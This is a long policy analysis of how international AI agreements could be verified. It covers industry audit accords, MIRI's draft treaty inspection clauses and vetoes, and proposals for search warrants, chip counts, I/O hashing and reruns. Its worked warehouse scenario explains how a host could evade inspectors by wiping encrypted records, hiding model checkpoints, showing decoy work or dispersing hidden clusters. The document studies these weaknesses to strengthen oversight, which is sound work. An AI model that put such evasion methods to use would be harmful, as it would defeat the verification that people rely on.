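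Still, AI companies have stayed in a market where a foreign authority can demand their source code, which is among the things they guard most closely. Many probably expect the Commission to ask rarely and to keep what it learns confidential. They would be more worried about an inspectorate that included officials from a rival power.

### Auditors chosen by the companies

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and has a committee of independent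 board members oversee the other three layers.

Unlike most pre-release testing, the accord covers training as well as deployment. During training, the companies are supposed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An auditor who checks that monitoring might see records that would also help check a limit on training. But in the text quoted by webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", so the auditor would check a ceiling on the size of training runs only if those controls set one.

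The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The quoted text does not require the company to share them with the government or the public. It says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. A company that dropped out would face some embarrassment and perhaps lose favor with the White House.

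The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date. The auditors will therefore be hired up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

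The dates at least make it possible to check whether the companies kept their promises. If auditors get used to examining training records under confidentiality rules, an international inspectorate could borrow their methods, but it could not simply rely on their conclusions, because each auditor works for the company it examines.

The Paris Call, signed on November 9, includes governments as well as companies, but its commitments are weaker still. Government.nl published the text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), while Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) uses the more common name. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already keeps outsiders away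 from part of its work can argue that it doesn't have to change anything.

Another, firmer passage commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognized by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight and with independent outside evaluation. How much this would require depends on how demanding each country's standards are. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The declaration doesn't specify who would check that the shutdown works, and it sets no penalty for breaking any of its promises. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

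The list of signatories to the AI safety declaration has changed. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, citing the Canadian government, counted six countries and ten companies and noted that others could still join. The Dutch government's version lists nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

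### What the access was exchanged for

Chip buyers and foreign data centers accept visits because they want American hardware, and AI companies accept the Commission's powers because they want European customers. In both cases the side asking for access can withhold something valuable without anyone else's vote. That is an advantage over the Security Council, which had to decide each time whether to punish Iraq, and over the IAEA, which has little of its own to withhold beyond technical assistance. The threat to withhold works only while the other side has no good substitute. A Chinese company that could buy equally good chips at home would have little reason to admit an American officer.

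AI companies have voluntarily let government testers use unreleased models with the safeguards removed, which is more access than many arms-control inspectors get to a weapon. But the companies could choose what to share, and they have mostly shared it with their own government or a close ally.

American end-use checks in China are the closest thing to inspection between rivals. American officials have visited Chinese companies with the Chinese government's cooperation, which shows that Beijing will admit them when the consequences of refusing are serious enough. But the visits concern American goods, and the Chinese ministry controls the schedule. No public agreement lets the United States or China send inspectors into the other's frontier data centers to find out what is being trained there. The two governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents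 agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither step created a right to inspect.

All of this access also depends on the outsider already knowing about a recorded sale, an application for chips, or a model that a company has announced or volunteered. An end-use officer who suspects that smuggled chips are running in an unreported building has no buyer of record to ask for a visit, and threatening to cut off legal sales may have little effect on someone who buys on the black market.

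## Inspection clauses in draft AI agreements

Several proposals for AI agreements would open unreported buildings to challenge inspections. The most detailed is a draft by the governance team at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team wants governments to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) until researchers know how to build it safely. Its draft has two versions, which differ on who decides whether an inspection takes place.

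### MIRI's two drafts

The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and create an international agency to check compliance. Its authors say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration.

An Executive Council of 15 states would oversee the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten. A majority of the council could approve a challenge inspection, and no state would have a veto.

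By November 2025 the team had dropped the agency. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the council initially has two members, the United States and China, and needs consensus to approve an inspection. A technical body coordinates the checking, but the two countries do much of it themselves.

The inspection clause is otherwise nearly the same in both versions:

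- An inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Any member can ask for one, and the council can also act on its staff's analysis.
- The state must open the site within 24 hours of the call for an inspection.
- During those hours, officials from a member state may watch the site and search any person or vehicle that leaves.
- The inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must both approve the inspectors.
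- No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

As drafted, this is much faster than a chemical weapons challenge inspection, which can leave an undeclared factory five days to prepare. The right to search people also matters, because under the chemical rules an employee can walk out with a computer drive. But the drafts do not explain how foreign officials would reach an undeclared building in time to search anyone. Those officials might have to be inspectors already stationed at declared data centers nearby.

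### Who can stop an inspection

| Agreement | Council members | What stops an inspection | Can the accused state vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 | 31 votes against it | No |
| Earlier MIRI draft | 15 | Eight members not voting for it | Yes, if it has a seat |
| Later MIRI draft | Two at first | One member's objection | Yes |

Under the later draft, the United States and China, the two countries that are most important to check, can each veto inspections of their own sites. Both sit on the council that must approve inspection requests, and no rule requires a member to recuse itself when the request concerns its own territory. If the United States asked to inspect a building in China, for example, China could block the request.

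The commentary describes the clause as modeled on the chemical weapons challenge inspection, but the clause requires a vote to approve an inspection, whereas the Convention lets one proceed unless a vote blocks it. The commentary also compares the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, where no state has a veto. Russia and China voted against reporting Iran in September 2026 but could not block the decision.

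The 15-member council has no veto, but it must vote to approve an inspection, so an abstention helps the accused state. If the council followed the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule instead, an inspection would go ahead unless 12 members voted to stop it. With both parties to the dispute excluded, any two of the remaining 13 members could let the inspection proceed by not voting against it.

Requiring consensus also weakens the 24-hour rule. The 24 hours start only when the council calls for the inspection, and neither draft sets a deadline for the council's decision. The accuser must first show its information to the council, which on a two-member council includes the accused. If the United States accused China, China would learn which building the Americans suspected, and perhaps how they had found it, and could discuss the matter for weeks while its engineers deleted records. The earlier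 draft has a milder version of this weakness because the United States and China would always have seats but could not hold up a majority.

The paper argues for a council of two because an agreement is unlikely to work without both leading AI powers and a small council can change the rules quickly. The design is also meant to preserve as much of each power's autonomy as possible, so each would run its own verification effort with its own intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to pass on everything it learned to both governments.

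These are good reasons for requiring consensus to change the limits on training, because neither power could then relax them alone. They are much weaker reasons for requiring consensus on inspections, because a disagreement over an undeclared building then stops the inspection. By contrast, the same draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data center for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, so a disagreement there stops the training.

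A blocking vote could fix this. Inspections would go ahead unless both members voted to stop them, so each power could inspect the other on demand. The draft already guards against too many requests by limiting them to 20 a year. At present that limit hardly matters to the United States or China, since either could refuse any request. It mainly protects other countries, which have no vote. It is doubtful that the two powers would sign such a text, given Washington's retreat on missile inspections in 1987.

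The consensus rule would work best for a hidden data center in a third country, because neither power would have to vote for its own inspection, though either could still block an inspection to protect an ally.

### What happens after a refusal

Neither draft has a specific rule for a state that still refuses access after 24 hours. Baker and colleagues suggested treating refusal as a sign of guilt or defining it as a violation, but the drafts do neither explicitly. A refusal would break the duty to grant access, and the council can respond to violations by ordering more monitoring, requiring a state to give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. In the earlier draft this takes a majority. In the later one, the United States or China could block any finding against itself, and if it had vetoed the inspection, refusing access would not be a violation.

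Both drafts also permit "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. A member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may act as a last resort, without the council's prior approval. The council reviews the action afterwards, but in the later draft an attacker with a seat on the council could veto any criticism. A power that could not get inspectors into a suspected site would have few options between sanctions and an attack.

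The authors argue that an open threat deters cheating better than an implied one, and that a written rule can limit abuse. But inspectors lost access after the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran, both precedents in the later draft's commentary.

A state that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters from its territory or make them permanently unusable. The authors concede that such barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

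### Permanent monitoring above 16 chips

The drafts use challenge inspections mainly to find what states have not declared, and require permanent monitoring of everything else. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, whether the chips share a building or only a fast network. Members would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

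Owners could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. A company or university with a smaller cluster might have to move it to a monitored facility and use it remotely.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The authors calculate that the chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 200 years, so the limit looks far too strict to anyone who worries only about the largest models. The authors chose a low ceiling because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms keep reducing the computation a given ability requires.

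At declared clusters, both drafts require "continuous on-site verification" of how the chips are used, through a mix of resident inspectors, cameras and technical checks. Inspectors would not have to justify each visit or give notice. If the technical body (or, in the earlier draft, the agency) decided it could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, which puts the burden of proof on the owner. But in the later draft, each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and so could keep its own chips running.

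The authors want inspectors on site because they do not trust the security of today's chips enough to rely on remote monitoring. They estimate that two to five years of research could change this. They cite as precedents American nuclear power plants, which each have two resident inspectors from the federal regulator, and slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a government inspector present. These examples show that a business can operate under constant inspection, but the inspectors work for its own government. Foreign inspectors monitored former missile factories under the INF Treaty, but only from the perimeter.

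Military and intelligence data centers would be the hardest to monitor. Both drafts allow different treatment for sensitive clusters, and the later one mentions more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. The authors accept that other members may find this unfair. The exception also gives a government planning a forbidden training run an obvious place to put it. Scher and Thiergart see a similar problem with rules for every data center above about 5 megawatts, which would cover classified government networks where inspections may be politically difficult. They prefer rules about AI chips, partly because more than 80 percent of data center power goes to other kinds of computing.

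The low limit also makes undeclared clusters much harder to police. The authors themselves expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips. Clusters must be declared from 16 chips upward, but satellites can reliably detect only sites several hundred times larger. For clusters between those sizes, other countries would depend on sales records, informants, the honesty of local police and challenge inspections.

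Twenty inspections a year would not cover much in that range. An appendix to the later draft suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter, because a smelter has the power supply a large data center needs. Judging by its mission numbers, UNSCOM averaged about 35 missions a year in Iraq, a much smaller country than the United States or China.

### Search warrants from an international judge

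*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by one of MIRI's authors, proposes another way to authorize a search. It lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain kinds of AI research, including international search warrants for buildings, files and computers. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant. Scher wants the process to be international because local authorities might go easy on their own researchers and foreign ones might overreach. To prevent tip-offs, the searches could come at short notice with no right of refusal, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

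The proposal's main attraction is that a state would consent once, when it accepted the judge, and could not vote on each search. This would remove the veto from the later MIRI draft. A judge could also look at secret evidence without showing it to the accused government, although Scher does not discuss this.

The proposal is only a paragraph long, however. It sets no notice period or standard of evidence, and it has no provision for a government that will not accept any judge or sends the searchers away. American law could also be an obstacle, since an international judge's signature might not satisfy an American court that requires probable cause.

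Warrants are better suited to policing research than to policing training. Scher cites a study that found that about half of the new methods used in two leading models were developed on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. No inspector could find every cluster of that size, and the MIRI drafts would not require anyone to declare one. But researchers write down their ideas and results, so a search of files could turn up evidence where there is no data center to inspect.

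Scher ranks warrants fifth of eight methods for finding secret projects, behind whistleblowers, two kinds of intelligence gathering and interviews. The paper warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. For known AI companies, it suggests full-time auditors on the premises. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest challenge, and a warrant is of little help until someone has identified the building to search.

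### Trial audits of the largest clusters

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would begin with shared tests and safety standards and introduce inspections only in its fifth phase. Even then, it would run only trial audits, limited to the largest clusters. Inspectors might check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their remote monitoring features. They would not need to read the owner's code or see what the chips were computing.

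Belfield gives historical reasons for this caution. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The IAEA had existed for thirteen years before states agreed on its model text for inspections.

Belfield has a clearer answer to refusal than MIRI does. Belfield proposes a companion agreement that would stop members from exporting advanced chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. Stockpiling would not protect a state for long, because chips become outdated within a few years. The threat depends on a few American allies continuing to control the supply, and Belfield admits that restricting exports would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries.

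The plan also leaves out China, the country American officials would most want to inspect. Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies because of general hostility between the US and China, Chinese anger at export controls and Western fear of espionage. Audits of the largest known clusters would also not find a hidden one. This matters less to Belfield than to MIRI, because Belfield assumes the most advanced training will need enormous sites, perhaps 5 gigawatts by 2030. Belfield acknowledges the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made such clusters unnecessary.

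### What the proposals have in common

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including MIRI's later draft but not Belfield's plan or Scher's search warrants. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors; the exception is *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre. Six include challenge inspections, which are missing from Aguirre's essay and from a proposal by Miotti and colleagues. The comparison records only whether a proposal contains a measure. It leaves aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that largely determine whether inspectors gain access.

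Koopmanschap and Barten also list challenge inspections among the ways to monitor known facilities. They separately list satellites, informants and other sources of intelligence as ways to find hidden chips. This division is reasonable because inspectors can confirm a suspicion only after someone else has raised it. One of the six proposals with challenge inspections, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, includes none of the methods on the second list.

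The terms differ widely where authors have written them down:

| Proposal | Trigger | Notice | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Credible information and a majority vote | 24 hours | No specific rule; a majority can punish a violation |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Credible information and consensus | 24 hours | No specific rule; punishment needs consensus |
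| Scher | A judge's warrant | Short, with no figure | None stated |
| Belfield | None; the agency audits the largest clusters | None stated | Loss of access to advanced chips |

Baker and colleagues' report is a guide to methods and contains no treaty text. Its approach to verification combines six largely independent checks, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. These three need relatively little preparation and could supply the credible information that MIRI's clause requires.

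An inspection clause is also little evidence that inspectors could catch a determined cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale for AI audits by Miles Brundage and colleagues. The highest level, which they consider not yet feasible, combines short-notice inspections with destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception.

### Industrial secrets

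MIRI's later draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information, and its move to a two-power council makes a leak more likely. Under the earlier draft, the agency would keep what it learned about a declared training run to itself unless it found a violation. Under the later one, American and Chinese inspectors would both review the training code before a run could start, and the technical body could not withhold anything from either government.

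Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, but they can remember what they read. Scher notes that the secrets behind AI algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to protect. MIRI could answer that permitted runs may use only methods on an approved list, so the code should contain little that is new, but this would not reassure a company worried about its training data.

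The rules for challenge inspections are less detailed. Inspectors must take "absolute care" of sensitive information and report only what is relevant to the agreement, but neither draft specifies what the host may cover up or what it must show instead. The chemical weapons rules set out both in detail. The omission could lead to disputes when inspectors arrive, with only 24 hours to settle them.

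Researchers hope technology will reduce the problem. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations to human inspectors, though inspectors would need to know that it had read everything and that nobody had tricked it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues more generally that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

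### The missing political will

MIRI says that the political will for its agreement does not exist. It wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. Belfield reports a related criticism of proposals for an "IAEA for AI", which is that governments broadly agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI. Belfield answers that testing new models will produce the missing evidence.

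MIRI's *Summary* replies that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis, a near miss or something else suddenly changes that. Baker and colleagues make the same point, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated fairly quickly. This is plausible, but a crisis could also persuade each side to race ahead. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can check each other. On that view, it makes sense to develop inspection methods before governments ask for them.

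MIRI also describes a gradual path. The two powers would first make joint declarations. In the second stage, they would tell each other confidentially where their data centers are and give advance notice of large training runs. They would test verification methods together in the third stage, and the full inspection clause would come only in the fourth.

Consensus fits this gradual path better than it fits the final agreement. Leaders who are only beginning to trust each other might well insist on a veto. But the full agreement assumes leaders so alarmed by superintelligence that they would halt its development for decades and accept military strikes on violators. Such leaders would have strong reasons to want inspections the other side could not block.

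## The three access models applied to a data center and a training run

The rules for Iraq, for chemical weapons and for nuclear safeguards differ on most of the six features of an inspection right.

| Feature | Imposed access in Iraq | Challenge inspection | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The inspectors' own choice | Another member's stated concern | None at declared nuclear sites; a question or inconsistency at most other places |
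| Who can stop it | Nobody, lawfully | 31 of the 41 Executive Council members, within 12 hours | No council vote; at some places a state that is unable to give access can offer a substitute |
| Notice | None required | 12 hours before the team lands, then up to 108 hours before entry | 24 hours, or two on a nuclear site where inspectors are already working |
| Places | Anywhere | Anywhere | Declared places, and any other place the agency names |
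| What the state may withhold | Nothing | Secrets unrelated to chemical weapons | Weapons know-how, security details and commercial secrets |
| After a refusal | The Security Council decides each time | The refusal is a breach, which other members judge | The agency's Board can report the state to the Security Council |

None of the three access models was designed with computers in mind. Suppose an AI agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and requires members to declare their clusters of AI chips. One member has installed 10,000 undeclared H100s in a former warehouse beside an electrical substation. A rival's analysts notice in satellite images that the building has cooling towers, which a warehouse that small would not need. The rival requests an inspection just as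 a prohibited training run begins.

Under the rules imposed on Iraq, inspectors could arrive at a data center unannounced, walk into the machine hall and copy any record they wanted. Resolution 707 forbade Iraq to destroy relevant material without UNSCOM's consent, so the operator could not lawfully delete such records on its own. If the operator obeyed these rules, inspectors would catch a violation in progress. But in March 1996 Iraq kept a team outside a ministry for about seventeen and a half hours despite the rules, and an operator could wipe a data center's records in far less time.

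Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection rules, the host would not have to let inspectors in until 120 hours after learning which building was under suspicion. Inspectors could monitor the exits for part of that time, but they may not unreasonably hamper the site's normal operation, so the chips could keep running until the team got in. The team could also sample the air, soil and waste water, but a training run would leave no trace in them.

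Complementary access would be faster. The agency could cite the cooling towers as an inconsistency and request entry with 24 hours' notice; the two-hour rule would not apply. Once inside, inspectors would have to begin with environmental samples, but a swab from a server would not show what the server has computed. They would need the host's consent for anything more than a look around and a radiation reading. An AI agreement could borrow the timing of complementary access but would need its own list of what inspectors may do.

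### How long a forbidden run takes

A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 990 trillion operations a second would need about 700,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 of them would need about 70 hours.

| Chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 70 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 70 hours | 10 months |

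Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve these times, and breakdowns would lengthen them.

With 120 hours' notice, the host of the warehouse could start the run after learning of the inspection, finish it and still have two days to clear up. If 24 hours' notice arrived at a random moment during a run, the host would have about a one in three chance of finishing before the inspectors entered. With two hours' notice, the chance would fall to about 3 percent.

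The largest data centers are much faster than the warehouse. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site holds chips equal to 199,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in three and a half hours. Two hours' notice would be long enough to complete more than half of such a run. At a ceiling of 10²⁷, however, a five-day delay would barely change how much of its run the warehouse had completed.

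### What is left after a delay

The building, its substation connection, its cooling equipment and most of its chips would still be there after five days. Ten thousand H100s typically fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. Trucks could remove them in that time, but a convoy is hard to hide from a rival that is already watching, and the host would have to explain an empty hall with 10 megawatts of power and cooling. A much smaller cluster could disappear completely. A container with 100 chips fits on one truck, which could leave within a day of the notice, before the chemical rules require anyone to record departures.

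The records are far easier to destroy. If the drives are encrypted, an operator can make them unreadable within seconds by deleting the key. An employee could also carry out the trained model. One with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A host can also interrupt a run without losing much. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, in which a cluster of 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Developers expect such failures, so they save copies of the partly trained model during training. The host could stop the run, hide the latest copy, load harmless work for the inspectors to find, and resume the run after they left.

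Some evidence would survive because the operator does not hold it. The electricity company might have a record of the roughly 700 megawatt-hours the run consumed, the chip sellers would have invoices, and the technicians would remember what they had worked on. A government running a secret project could probably suppress most of this at home, though it would have less control over foreign sellers.

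Cutting the notice from 24 hours to two would therefore make it harder to finish a run or move hardware, but would do little to protect the records. Inspectors can get those only by arriving without warning or by already having a record that the host cannot alter.

### Why managed access fits computers badly

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets a host cover its computers, log them off and turn off "data indicating devices". If a host did this in the warehouse, inspectors would walk between rows of covered cabinets with every screen and power meter off. They could confirm that the building was a data center, but the cooling towers would already have suggested that.

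The host would still have to try to show that the covered equipment was not being used for a prohibited purpose. A glimpse under a cover or from the doorway would not show this, because a chip training an illegal model looks exactly like one answering users' questions. The inspection would therefore depend almost entirely on what else the host offered, and the Convention gives no guidance on what would be convincing evidence of how a computer is being used.

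If the host lost its right to cover things, inspectors with full access to a running cluster could copy the model and the code. Few companies or governments would agree to such access.

A better precedent is the rule that lets the host limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. The equivalent for a data center would be a test showing whether a forbidden run took place, without revealing the code. But chemists at the 2002 workshop disliked software that reduced their results to a yes or no, because they could not tell whether the machine was working. An inspector would have the same complaint about a computer the host supplied.

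### Counting chips and choosing racks

Inspectors could start with the hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out a procedure for checking chips sold under American export rules:

- Inspectors read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compare them with the numbers reported to the US government.
- They review the inventory of each rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers.
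- They take photographs stamped with the time and location, and screenshots of the matching inventory records.
- They write a report that lists any discrepancies and the operator's explanations.

The sample can be fairly small. If a fraction *p* of the chips is missing, *k* random checks will find at least one gap with a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If 100 of the 10,000 chips declared at a data center were missing, 300 checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. The host could hide the gaps by borrowing chips for the day, so inspectors would also need cameras or seals between visits.

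Countries could begin such visits now, but the registry needed for the count would be harder to establish. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents and rates hardware inventory reports as low in feasibility because no central body has the authority to demand them. An agreement could create such a body, so this is more of an obstacle for unofficial efforts than for a treaty.

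Random selection also works better on racks than it did on the laboratory rooms in the 2002 exercise, because racks are largely interchangeable. To finish a forbidden run in 70 hours, a host would have to use all 10,000 chips, so every rack would hold part of the evidence. If the host used only a tenth of the racks, the run would take a month, and a random choice of 30 racks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one used in the run. Random selection prevents the host from steering inspectors toward machines that weren't involved, but the host could still clear all the machines beforehand, and inspectors would still need a safe way to examine what was in the memory.

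### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to preserve the evidence before anyone asks for it. The design uses hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash.

Devices on every cable between the data center and the outside world would hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the inspectors, while the host kept the traffic. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the host to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers would check the data without showing it to the inspectors. By the same arithmetic as for missing chips, 3,200 such challenges would have a 96 percent chance of exposing a host that had misreported 0.1 percent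 of its records, however much traffic there was.

Under this system the host gains nothing by deleting records during the notice period, because it could not answer the challenges without them. For this purpose, an inspection with five days' notice would then be nearly as useful as one with no notice.

The design also addresses the fear of spying. An optical splitter on the outgoing line would let the host see exactly what the inspectors receive and confirm that it contains only hashes. The device would rewrite parts of each data packet and change its timing to remove places where the host could hide messages. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other, which matters because suppliers can sabotage a chip in ways that are very hard to detect.

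So far this is a specification for a device that someone still has to build. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. They aim for a system that could serve sites with 100,000 chips or more. The limits are more serious than the price:

- Someone has to guard the building to make sure there is no unmonitored cable or radio link.
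- The device does not directly prevent a forbidden run. It is meant to stop the results from leaving through the cables, and would not catch a drive in an employee's pocket.
- A host could hide information in the text that users send to a model, which the device does not rewrite.
- The design does nothing about data centers that the host has not declared.

### Running the work again

Recorded traffic shows what went in and came out, but inspectors also need to check that the declared work explains it. To do this, they would rerun a random part of that work in a facility that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the facility could be in a neutral country, but warn that its hardware could require years of joint work, since any supplier of chips or memory might have planted a back door. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating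 calculations on several kinds of machine, so that the check does not depend on one supplier. It also proposes physical isolation from outside networks and memory wiping, and limits the extra work by sampling from records that the host has already committed to.

Baker and colleagues list further unsolved problems. A host might write code that passes a partial rerun even though it did something different in the original run. The same AI calculation can also give slightly different results each time it runs, and if inspectors allow for those differences, a host could hide some cheating within them.

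Some mismatches would have innocent causes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives the examples of a stray cosmic ray that flips a bit and evaluation software that misjudges an unusual case. If inspectors dismiss such anomalies, a cheat can blame every violation on a malfunction, but if they treat each one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The post cites the mistaken belief that Iraq still had banned weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs. Long trials at cooperative data centers could establish how often false alarms occur, and penalties for mismatches would be unwise before then.

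### Power readings and limits on the hardware

Less intrusive measurements are available sooner but provide weaker evidence. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests were done in cooperative data centers, and nobody has systematically tested such software against a host that disguises its work. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and no published study reports how often they produce false alarms.

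Inspectors could instead check that the hardware cannot carry out a large training run. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Engineers could probably set this up with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The method would become weaker if researchers kept finding ways to train models over slower connections.

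A more ambitious idea is to have each chip count its own operations in a record that the owner cannot alter. H100s already contain operation counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and the owner can reach them through the chip's software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and another four years for them to spread widely enough. It concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature.

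### Finding an undeclared cluster

The furniture warehouse would have none of this equipment, but inspectors there would have less to prove. If the agreement requires members to declare their chips, 10,000 undeclared H100s are a violation whatever they were used for, and the chips are also the evidence most likely to survive a delay. The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable is poorly suited to catching a training run in progress, but it might be fast enough to expose a hidden cluster of this size. The inspectors would still arrive too late to stop the model from being trained, and they might never find the copy.

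Inspectors would first have to know which building to visit. The public estimate is that satellites can reliably find data centers with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, if nobody is trying to hide them. Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably conceal clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would use about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters could do the work of 100,000 chips, and even if they cost 30 percent more than a single site, a government determined to cheat could afford them. Scher and Thiergart expect searches for buildings to be effective only for much larger clusters, perhaps above 50,000 chips.

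Intelligence agencies may do better, but no public source gives a figure for what they can find. Small sites are difficult to find because there are so many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records would help, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power around the clock, and the host's utilities would have to cooperate. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the country.

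Even the search for openly built data centers leaves gaps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that its researchers estimate a site's power by measuring chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI acknowledges it will miss some obscure sites, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a site it has found. Official papers are not enough either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two large projects, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with the companies' announcements and found that the images and announcements did not always match.

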